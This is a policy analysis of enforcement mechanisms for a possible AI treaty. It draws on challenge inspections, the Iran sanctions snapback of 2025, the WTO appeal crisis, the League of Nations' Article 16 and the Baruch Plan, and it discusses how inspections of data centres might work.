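The 1996 *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (CTBT) uses both votes to approve an action and votes to stop one. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling for samples requires 26 votes in favour.

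The 30-vote threshold was a compromise. Some Western negotiators had wanted inspections to begin unless the council voted them down, while China held out for a two-thirds majority in favour, or 34 votes. Negotiators of an AI treaty should expect a similar argument.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a 24-day limit on disputes over access to undeclared sites. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at such a site, it could ask to visit. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it.

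The commission had eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. Access questions required consensus or five votes, according to *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The five Western members could therefore outvote the other three. The deal did not guarantee the sequence Alterman describes in an analysis for an Israeli security institute, a majority decision followed by an inspection. Without five votes, the commission would have given no advice, and the deadline would have passed with the dispute unresolved.

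When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, the remaining Western members had four votes, one short of the five needed to approve an inspection. A rule requiring five votes to stop an inspection would have worked much better after the American exit, because Iran, China and Russia would still have needed two more.

The procedure also had no effect on requests the IAEA made under a separate inspection agreement with Iran, which set no such limit on disputes. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two sites under that agreement, and Iran kept the inspectors out until late August.

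The procedure at the World Trade Organization (WTO) is the hardest of the four to vote down. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a panel of experts could rule on a dispute, but the ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. Since 1995, the members have had to adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. The winner can therefore block a rejection by objecting.

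The table applies each rule to the imaginary council above, scaling the majorities to 51 members. It treats adopting a WTO report as if it were approving an inspection. In the Iran deal and the WTO, the two parties to the dispute can also take part in the decision.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Result | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 39 votes against stop it | Goes ahead | 39 of the 49 voters |
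| CTBT, to begin | 30 votes in favour start it | Fails | 20 of the 49 voters, by withholding support |
| CTBT, to continue | 26 votes against stop it | Continues | 26 of the 49 voters |
| Iran deal, five-eighths majority | 32 votes in favour approve it | Fails | 20 members, who can include the accused |
| WTO panel report | Consensus against rejects it | Goes ahead | Nobody, unless the requesting state agrees |
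| Trade rules before 1995 | Consensus in favour approves it | Fails | The accused alone |

The advantage of a reversed vote is greater than the figures show. An accused government can block the start of a CTBT inspection by persuading 20 others to do nothing, but to block a chemical inspection in the imaginary council, it would have to persuade 39 to take its side in public within 12 hours.

A favourable default does not help much if a single objection can overturn it. The Iran deal also regulated sales of nuclear-related goods to Iran. A working group would recommend a sale if no member objected within 30 working days. But one objection was enough to interrupt the process, and an appeal to the Joint Commission required consensus, which gave the objector a second veto.

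Letting requests go ahead unless they are voted down also makes it easier to harass a rival with baseless ones. Under the CTBT, the council can make a state that files a baseless request pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the council. The milder remedy in the Chemical Weapons Convention is to consider charging the requesting state for some of the cost.

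### The inspection that nobody requests

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In its first twenty years, OPCW inspectors carried out about 6,600 routine inspections of declared sites, by Greengarden's count.

Governments have suspected each other of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of a workshop of 28 experts, notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. The United States had never asked for an inspection in Iran.

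Tucker gives three reasons why states hesitate to request an inspection: political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. A requesting state has to name the site and explain its suspicion, which may reveal how it learned about the site. The accused state can then ask to inspect one of the accuser's military laboratories.

A request might also fail to produce useful evidence. An inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Tucker thinks inspectors are unlikely to find a "smoking gun" but might find a pattern of discrepancies. If they find nothing, the accused government can present the result as proof of its innocence.

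Syria joined the convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons in its civil war. A chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, firing 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre alone. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection, since they knew where the sites were and could have told inspectors.

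This argument is stronger for undeclared sites than for Barzah, where the OPCW's Council had already ordered twice-yearly inspections and inspectors had found nothing inconsistent with the convention in November 2017. Even so, Syria had gained time by postponing the first visit because of "security concerns", and the team got in more than five weeks after the OPCW had given notice.

A challenge inspection would have faced tighter deadlines. The convention's verification annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*) requires the inspected state to provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. It also requires any alternative perimeter to include the whole of the requested one, which rules out the much smaller perimeter that Greengarden expects Syria would have proposed. The state could still propose a perimeter so large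 that the inspectors would not have time to search most of the buildings inside it.

Syria might also have argued that the request was premature. China, Iran and Russia have maintained that a state must exhaust consultations before it can request an inspection. The EU replies that under Article IX states only "should, whenever possible" try to clarify matters first, and that the negotiators chose this wording over a firmer "shall". The EU's reading is better, because the same sentence expressly preserves the right to request an inspection. But whatever the wording, Syria could still have refused entry, breaking the convention again.

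The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014, was a less confrontational option. It could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons without saying who. The mission reached Douma and concluded that the attack there had probably involved chlorine. Governments that could get some of the facts this way had less reason to try an untested procedure.

Defenders of challenge inspections reply that the inspections deter cheating even if nobody requests one. John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in January 2002 that they deterred would-be violators as well as helping to find facts. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors might arrive at short notice. Nobody can count the plants that governments decided not to build, so the absence of requests does not prove that the procedure has failed.

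Challenge inspections deter cheating only if states believe that someone would request one. According to Tucker, some officials already feared in 2002 that the procedure would lose credibility if it stayed unused. Syria's conduct supports that fear. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to Syria's chemical weapons programme, far more than the government had declared. Assad had apparently not worried much about challenge inspections, although the civil war and Russian protection make him an unusual case.

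### An appeal body without members

Governments often used the WTO's procedure, but it stalled because appointments to the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings, required ordinary consensus rather than a reversed vote. The body was supposed to have seven members and needed three for each case. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 only one member remained, whose term ended a year later.

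A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but there is nobody to hear the appeal, and the other members may not adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. The losing government can therefore block the report by appealing, just as it could veto a report before the vote was reversed. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the EU in a dispute over nickel exports.

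The American complaints had some substance. In February 2020 the US trade representative's office accused the Appellate Body of repeatedly ignoring its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. The wider complaint was that its judges were making law. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) connects the backlash to an imbalance between WTO members' rule-making, which mostly failed, and the dispute system, which was extraordinarily active, so that the judges seemed to be developing the law by themselves. Near-automatic adoption made this worse, because a government that disliked a ruling had no realistic way to stop it, although it could stop appointments to the Appellate Body.

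An AI treaty with a reversed vote would have to protect its inspectorate from the same tactic. Inspectors and judges could stay in office until their successors arrive, and the previous year's budget could continue if the parties fail to agree on a new one. The treaty could also let a finding stand if no appeal panel has met within, say, 30 days. A government could still leave or refuse to pay, but it would have to do so openly.

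### Inspecting a data centre

If an AI treaty had a council of many states, a rule that inspections go ahead unless voted down could get inspectors to a data centre before the accused government had time to organise opposition. A treaty between only the United States and China would have no neutral members to vote, so either one side would have a right to inspect or the other would have a veto. New START avoided this problem by letting Russia and the United States each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. The annual limit, rather than a council, kept either side from using inspections to harass the other.

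The chemical convention's record suggests that some inspections should not require an accusation. An AI inspectorate could visit declared data centres at random times, so that no government would have to accuse another or reveal its intelligence. Challenge inspections would still be necessary for undeclared sites, and they would probably remain rare.

In a very large training run, a few days' delay before access gives a company little extra computing but plenty of time to delete records. In the 108 hours that the chemical convention allows, the company in the earlier example would complete about 8 per cent of a run at the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. In the Iran deal's 24 days, it would complete about 41 per cent.

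Access is harder to arrange because a data centre may contain a company's model, its training methods and its customers' private data, all of which a rival's inspectors would have good reason to want. The chemical convention addresses this kind of problem through *managed access*, which lets the inspected state hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. The state must still make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' suspicions by other means, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a breach.

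Britain tested managed access in trial inspections of its own government facilities. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, reported at Tucker's workshop that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". This is encouraging, but a trial at home is an easier test than an inspection prompted by a rival's accusation.

Several of the convention's measures would need changes before they could work in a data centre:

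| Measure at a chemical site | Equivalent at a data centre |
|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover custom designs, but leave the chips and their serial numbers visible |
| Log off computers | Keep them running, because they hold the evidence |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Run a program that reveals only whether the total computation exceeded the limit |
| Let inspectors choose buildings at random | Let them choose racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, at random |
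| Watch the vehicles leaving the site | Preserve network and usage records, because a model can leave by cable |

Random selection would work fairly well for counting equipment. If a company had misdeclared the contents of 5 per cent of its racks, inspectors who opened 60 at random would find at least one misdeclared rack about 95 per cent of the time. That would tell them what hardware the company had, but to learn what it had computed they would need the usage records and a program that both governments trusted. The host would worry that the program copied secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the host had supplied it with false records. The two sides would have to agree on the program and test it before any dispute arose, because 108 hours is far too short to negotiate one. The duty to preserve records would have to begin when the host received notice, not when the inspectors arrived.

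A government could still insist that a whole site, most plausibly a military data centre, was too secret to enter. The treaty could let the inspectorate certify a breach if the government provided neither access nor adequate alternative evidence by the deadline. That would make stalling pointless, but the inspectorate would sometimes find a government in breach only for protecting a genuine secret. Negotiators might prefer to exempt a short list of military sites and limit each to too few chips for a prohibited training run.

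## The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025

In September 2025 UN sanctions on Iran came back into force, although Russia and China opposed them and both hold a veto on the Security Council. The Council didn't vote to restore the sanctions. A clause it had adopted ten years earlier brought them back automatically, thirty days after Britain, France and Germany sent it a letter. No other recent automatic clause has been tested so thoroughly against governments that wanted it to fail, and those governments still deny that it worked.

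### How Resolution 2231 turned the veto round

The Security Council has 15 members, and a binding resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member (the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France). Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. The resolutions ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb, imposed an arms embargo and froze assets. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for an end to those sanctions.

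The negotiators worried that if Iran broke the deal, a permanent member of the Security Council would veto new sanctions, as the arms control specialist Kelsey Davenport explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. They addressed this in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal (UN, 2015). Under paragraph 11, a state that participates in the deal can notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance of commitments". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so. Under paragraph 12, if the Council does not adopt such a resolution, the six earlier sanctions resolutions "shall apply in the same manner as they applied before", starting at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

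Permanent members keep their veto under this procedure, but they can only use it to bring the sanctions back. If France sends the notice and all 14 other members want to keep the sanctions lifted, France can veto the resolution and the sanctions return. In an ordinary vote on new sanctions, France would need eight other votes and no veto from Russia or China. Russia could not keep the sanctions lifted by preventing the vote, because they return if the Council fails to adopt the resolution for any reason.

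The legal effect is the strictest of the four steps in this automatic clause, with its time fixed to the minute. The trigger is a notice stating what one government believes, so the government that complains also makes the finding. Under paragraph 13, that government can also stop the process and keep the sanctions lifted by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved.

The rule for lifting the sanctions had been more demanding than the rule for restoring them. They ended only after the Council received an IAEA report confirming that Iran had taken a list of specified steps, whereas a letter from one of Iran's negotiating partners could bring them back. Iran had no comparable remedy if a partner broke the deal. The resolution names Iran among the participants, so on a literal reading Iran could also have sent a notice, but the only result would have been sanctions on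 Iran. Iran had instead stated on record that it would treat a return of the sanctions as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal.

Snapback also depended on having earlier sanctions to restore. The six resolutions already existed, with a list of people and companies attached, and governments had applied them before. A first AI treaty would have no earlier penalties, so its drafters would have to write the penalties in full beforehand and get the states that might suffer them to agree.

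### The American attempt of 2020

In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use snapback because a UN arms embargo on Iran was about to expire. It argued that it was still a participant because paragraph 10 of the resolution lists it by name and nothing in the text removes a state for leaving. Most of the Council's members replied that a state could not abandon the deal and remain a participant in it. The Council's president took the same view, according to Just Security.

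The United States announced in September 2020 that the sanctions had returned. UN staff did not restore the sanctions list, hardly any other government acted, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The drafters had prevented anyone from voting down a valid notice, but they had not appointed anyone to decide whether a notice was valid. Each government had to decide for itself, and in 2020 nearly all of them reached the same conclusion. An AI treaty with a similar procedure can easily close this particular gap, and should, by stating whether a party that has withdrawn keeps the right to start a penalty.

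### Thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, had stayed in the deal. They had had grounds for complaint since 2019, when Iran began exceeding the deal's limits after the American exit. Two things made them act in August 2025. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. And Resolution 2231 and its snapback mechanism were due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

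The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, met its inspection obligations and addressed their concerns about its highly enriched uranium (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). The two sides met in Geneva on 25 August but did not reach an agreement. The E3 notified the Council on 28 August, so the 30 days would end about three weeks before the resolution expired.

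No member proposed a resolution in the first ten days, so South Korea, which held the presidency in September, had to propose one. Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September to restart cooperation, but the E3 thought the arrangement insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

On 19 September, the Council voted on South Korea's draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the UN. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so Britain and France didn't need their vetoes. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because if the E3 had needed a resolution to impose sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it even if the same nine members had voted for it.

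Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026. Their draft, printed in the UN Security Council's *China and Russian Federation* (2025), would have delayed snapback too, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 26 September it also failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. The sanctions returned the next day at 8 p.m. in New York, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). That was midnight GMT, so some accounts date the return to 27 September and others to 28 September.

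Triggering snapback was a choice, and the E3 had been choosing not to do it since 2019. Their statement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *UN Imposes Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2025), nevertheless said that because of Iran's repeated breaches they "had no choice but to trigger the snapback procedure". By Britain's count, the IAEA had described Iran's nuclear escalation in more than 60 reports over six years. None of those reports started the process, because the clause was triggered by a government's notice, not by a measurement. The fixed expiry date put more pressure on the E3 than any breach had, since after 18 October they could no longer have threatened Iran with snapback.

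### Whether the notice was valid

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the notice had no legal force and that the sanctions never returned. Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* sets out the four parts of their argument.

The three objecting governments first deny that the E3 had standing, meaning the right to use the procedure. The E3 had promised to help Iran benefit from the lifting of sanctions, but after the American exit, European trade with Iran collapsed, and the E3 kept some restrictions of their own. The governments' joint letter cites the International Court of Justice's opinion on Namibia, which held that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. France replies that it never violated the deal. The court has been cautious about such arguments. It has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases at the outset over a claimant's bad conduct, although it has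 left open whether such conduct could matter later in a case. Resolution 2231 requires only that the notice come from a participant state. The E3 had not left the deal, so the objection that defeated the United States in 2020 did not apply to them.

The complaint about good faith concerns September's diplomacy. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the Cairo arrangement had answered the European concerns. He also claimed to have made progress with France on a further compromise, which the United States then blocked. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the E3 said Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer. Outsiders cannot tell who was more reasonable in private talks. Under paragraph 13, the participants "should strive to resolve the issue", which is weak language, and the complaining state decides whether they have succeeded.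 Even if the E3 negotiated badly, nothing in the resolution seems to cancel their notice as a result.

The most serious objection is that the E3 skipped a stage. Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out a dispute procedure. A complaint goes to the Joint Commission of the participants for 15 days, then to their foreign ministers for another 15 and to an advisory board for 15 more. The commission then has five days to consider the board's opinion. A participant that is still dissatisfied can then notify the Security Council. The E3 had started this procedure in 2020, but the commission never met to hear the complaint and the later stages didn't take place. The E3 had also made the same argument against Iran, saying it could not cut back its commitments before exhausting the procedure.

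Britain answered in the Council that the only requirement is a notice stating the participant's belief. The wording of the resolution supports this. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures, while paragraphs 11 and 12 open with "decides", the word the Council uses for binding commands. But the Council also endorsed the whole deal and annexed it to the resolution, so it is odd to read paragraph 11 of the resolution as if paragraph 36 of the deal did not exist. The European reading is better, but a court could reasonably disagree.

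The delay would have left the E3 too little time to restore sanctions if each stage had run its full length in turn. The dispute procedure would have taken 50 days, and snapback 30 more. Starting afresh on 28 August, the E3 would have finished the dispute procedure on 17 October, one day before the resolution expired. In the earlier example of an AI treaty, the company passed the limit on the 58th day of its training run. If it began the run on the day a rival complained, and the procedure took 80 days, the penalty would come about three weeks after the company passed the limit.

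The last objection, that the resolution and all the sanctions ended on 18 October 2025, adds nothing to the case against the E3. Paragraph 8 does set that end date, but under paragraph 9 the termination "shall not occur" if the old resolutions have returned through snapback, and paragraph 12 cancels paragraph 8 when they do. Whether the resolution expired therefore depends on whether the E3's notice was valid.

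The UN Secretariat, the Secretary-General's staff, came closest to making an authoritative finding. On 28 September its spokesperson's office announced that the six resolutions "have been re-applied", according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). The sanctions list reappeared with 43 people and 78 organisations, according to the UN text reproduced by Iran Watch (2025). Iran sent the Secretary-General a "categorical objection" the same day. Russia asked him to remove the announcement from the UN's website, arguing that the Secretariat should not take sides when the Council disagreed.

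Russia's objection had some merit, because the Secretariat has no power to settle a legal dispute between governments. But the American claim failed in 2020, when the Secretariat declined to act, and in 2025 governments that wanted to apply the sanctions had an official list to use. Iran still contests the Secretariat's position. In a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), it rejected the Secretary-General's latest report on Resolution 2231, arguing that the resolution no longer existed.

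### Sanctions in force but only partly applied

The clause legally restored the sanctions, on the better reading of the text and in the view of most of the Council, but it did much less to get them applied. The resolutions bind UN members, but each government has to put them into its own law, as Covington's *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran* (2025) points out. The EU issued the necessary regulations on the day the sanctions returned. The UK government reapplied 121 designations, the same as the number of names on the UN list. Russia and China say there are no restored sanctions to apply.

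Davenport expected little economic effect because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade that the deal allowed. The restored limits on weapons mattered more, since they made it illegal for Iran to supply drones to Russia. That ban depends on Russia's cooperation. In September 2026, Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine and of helping Iran evade sanctions.

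Snapback restored the UN's monitoring bodies too, at least on paper. One was the 1737 Committee, made up of all the Council's members and named after the resolution that created it, which handles exemptions and adds names to the list. The other was a panel of experts that investigates violations. The drafters had shielded the sanctions from a veto but had done nothing similar for these bodies, which went back to their old voting rules:

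| Step | What it requires | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring back the six resolutions | No vote; nine votes without a veto would have stopped it | Took effect on 28 September 2025 |
| Hold a Council meeting on the sanctions | Nine votes, with no right of veto | Held, over Russian and Chinese objections |
| Choose a chair for the committee | Agreement among all 15 members | No chair |
| Adopt the committee's agenda or add a name to its list | No objection from any member | No meetings |
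| Keep the expert panel going for another year | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| Freeze assets and stop arms shipments | Action by each government under its own law | Done by Britain and the EU; rejected by Russia and China |

The committee did not meet in the year after its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The dispute spread to the rest of the Council's work. Russia and China blocked the Council's programme for March 2026, and the members could not agree on chairs for their other committees. Pakistan proposed separating the Iran committee from the others so that the others could work. In March and June, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the sanctions, but lost both votes 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

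The expert panel existed for a year without any members. The UN proposed eight candidates in April 2026, but Russia and China rejected them all, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). An American resolution to extend the panel's mandate received 11 votes in favour on 17 September, but the two countries vetoed it. France said it would study other ways of enforcing the sanctions. According to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), one possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that several governments set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

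The WTO's appeal body failed in a similar way, when a government that could no longer block rulings blocked the appointment of judges instead. Resolution 2231 could have prevented some of this by renewing the panel's mandate automatically each year unless the Council voted to end it, and by letting the Secretary-General appoint the panel's members. The panel would then have reported on violations, but that would not have made Russia or China act on its reports.

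### Inspections after snapback

The E3 wanted inspectors back in Iran's nuclear sites, but the sanctions did not achieve this. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement once the sanctions returned. It had also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not, and President Masoud Pezeshkian ruled out leaving two days before the sanctions took effect. Over the following months, Iran let the IAEA visit some sites that the bombing had missed but kept inspectors away from the damaged ones.

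Snapback is only partly to blame for this. Iran had suspended cooperation in June 2025, two months before the E3's notice, and the United States and Israel attacked it again on 28 February 2026. Since that month inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station, according to a statement by the E3 and the United States in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The E3 and the United States also said that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium about 18 months earlier. Before the first attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran, Russia and China maintained in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. A six-month extension might have led to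 more inspections, or Iran might have kept refusing them.

The E3 could use snapback only once, and using it gave up a threat they had been able to bargain with for ten years. Any new sanctions would need an ordinary resolution, subject to the vetoes that snapback was meant to avoid. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that Russian and Chinese opposition made Council action unlikely.

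Lifting the restored sanctions would also take a new Council decision. In an interview reported in Khaleej Times' *UN chief calls US February attack on Iran 'miscalculation', says deal possible* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on 1 December 2026 that the United States and Iran could still reach a deal. If that deal included relief from UN sanctions, Russia and China would have to decide whether to vote to end measures that they say ended in 2025.

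## Automatic punishment: the argument for it and its record

Snapback could begin only when a government chose to use it. A stricter treaty would have made the penalty follow automatically from a breach, whether or not any government still wanted it. Diplomats have tried to write such clauses since the First World War. Proposed penalties range from a letter to the Security Council to a total trade ban and, in some recent proposals for AI treaties, force against data centres.

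### Why a government might tie its own hands

The argument for automatic punishment is that it deters breaches by making punishment more likely. Suppose a state would gain 10 units from a breach and lose 20 if other states punished it, but sees only a 40 per cent chance that they will. The expected penalty is 8, so the state expects to gain from the breach. If nobody could delay or veto the punishment, the chance might rise to 80 per cent and the expected penalty to 16, which is more than the gain. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, applied this reasoning to arms control in *After Detection—What?* (1961). He argued that detecting a violation deters nobody unless the violator then faces consequences.

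This calculation assumes that a complying state is never penalised. Suppose mistaken findings give a complying state a 35 per cent chance of the same penalty. Its expected penalty is then 7, so cheating adds only 9, which is again less than the gain from the breach. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as punishing the innocent. They can also account for a large share of penalties even when the test is good. If inspectors check 200 training runs a year, catch the two that break the limit and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others, about half of the penalties will fall on states that did nothing wrong. A council that has to vote before a penalty applies can at least ask for the finding to be checked again.

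The next premise is that governments hesitate once a breach has occurred. Threatening a penalty is easy because a government never has to carry out a threat that works. After a breach, the threat has failed, and carrying it out means losing trade or risking a war, mostly to deter others later. The evidence can usually be disputed too, which gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to wait.

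But governments hesitate to punish because punishing hurts them too, and a treaty does not change that. A government that would refuse to impose sanctions when asked might also refuse when obliged. Breaking its promise would embarrass the government, but that will change its decision only if imposing the sanctions does it fairly little harm.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of the remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a threat one would rather not carry out is believable only if one has given up the choice beforehand. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows this. A government can similarly hand the decision to an agent with fixed instructions, or sign a treaty under which a breach automatically triggers the penalty. If the commitment works, nobody has to carry out the penalty, so a government can sensibly commit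 to a penalty it would dread imposing.

Giving up the choice of whether to punish also gives up room to bargain. A state that might have stopped in return for leniency has less reason to stop if the full penalty will follow anyway. Schelling recognised a version of this danger, in which two sides commit themselves to incompatible positions and neither can back down. Drafters can reduce the danger by making the penalty end when the breach ends, but someone must then decide whether the breach has ended, which can be as contentious as deciding whether it happened.

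### A breach that counted as an act of war

The Covenant of the League of Nations, signed in 1919, contained a more sweeping automatic penalty than any major treaty since. Members promised to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these promises was "ipso facto" (by that very fact) deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others. The others promised to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately. Only military action required a recommendation from the Council.

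Article 16 specified a trigger and a legal effect, but it did not appoint anyone to decide whether a breach had occurred. In October 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member had a duty to decide this for itself. Article 16 called for an immediate and total trade ban, but the Assembly's resolutions, which were only guidance, allowed members to apply economic measures in stages and to postpone them for some states if this would reduce losses or help the common plan.

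Members had practical reasons for wanting this. The United States had not joined the League, so a British naval blockade of a covenant-breaker might have meant stopping American ships. Small states next to a large aggressor feared they would lose the most trade and face retaliation first.

When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, neither Japan nor China declared war, and the League's members never applied Article 16. They did apply it to Italy, which invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later, every Council member except Italy agreed that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant, and about 50 states in the Assembly soon accepted this finding. Agreement was easier because Italy had openly sent a large army across a border.

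The sanctions began on 18 November. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods, and they banned the export of certain materials to it, such as rubber and tin. The list omitted oil, coal and steel. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The Covenant had called for an end to all trade, but a committee chose which goods to stop.

Britain and France held back because they wanted Italy's support against Germany and feared that an oil embargo would provoke Benito Mussolini, the Italian dictator, into attacking them. They also had reason to doubt that an embargo would work while American companies were free to sell oil. In December their foreign ministers drew up a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, but Britain and France abandoned it after a public outcry. Italian troops captured Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League's members lifted the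 sanctions in July.

The League's experience supports the claim that governments hesitate, but it is poor evidence that an automatic clause stops them from hesitating. Britain and France had a treaty obligation that left very little room for interpretation, and they still decided how much of it to carry out based on what they stood to lose.

### Punishment without a veto

The United Nations, founded in 1945, replaced the League's promise of immediate punishment with Security Council votes that were subject to the veto. The United States proposed an exception for nuclear weapons, which its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, a new international authority would control nuclear production and carry out inspections. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system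 was working.

Baruch wanted "an international law with teeth in it", according to the text of his speech cabled by Australia's external affairs minister, Herbert Evatt. The law would include "condign", or fitting, punishments for violations, and no permanent member could use its veto to escape them. Time magazine reported that the speech met with warm approval, but that delegates privately called the part about the veto "unrealistic".

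Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, had overseen an earlier version of the plan that relied on warning instead of punishment. If a state seized the nuclear plants on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond as they chose. Acheson thought that Baruch's punishment clause added nothing, since punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto. This objection is strong because a state that has given up its veto by treaty can still use its army to resist punishment.

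Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks before working out controls. He rejected the American plan in July. The authority would have decided by majority vote, and Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, stresses that the majority belonged to the United States. The Soviet Union would also have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place.

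On 31 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan might well have failed even without the veto clause. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and the documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. Even so, the Soviet complaint about voting was sound. Removing the veto did not make punishment automatic, because somebody still had to find that a violation had occurred. That would have been decided by majority vote, and the Soviet Union could not win a majority. China could raise the same complaint about an AI inspectorate whose governing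 council consisted mostly of American allies.

### How long it took to report Iran

The IAEA's statute has a much gentler automatic clause, which requires only a report. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it "shall report" it to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls the process automatic "in theory". The Security Council does not have to act on the report.

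Pierre Goldschmidt, who used to run the IAEA's inspections department, pointed out the main gap. As Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, explained, the Board must report a finding, but the statute sets no deadline. The Board has twice used this freedom in dealing with Iran:

| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Director general reports Iran's failures | 10 November 2003 | 31 May 2025 |
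| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| Security Council imposes new sanctions | 23 December 2006 | None by December 2026 |

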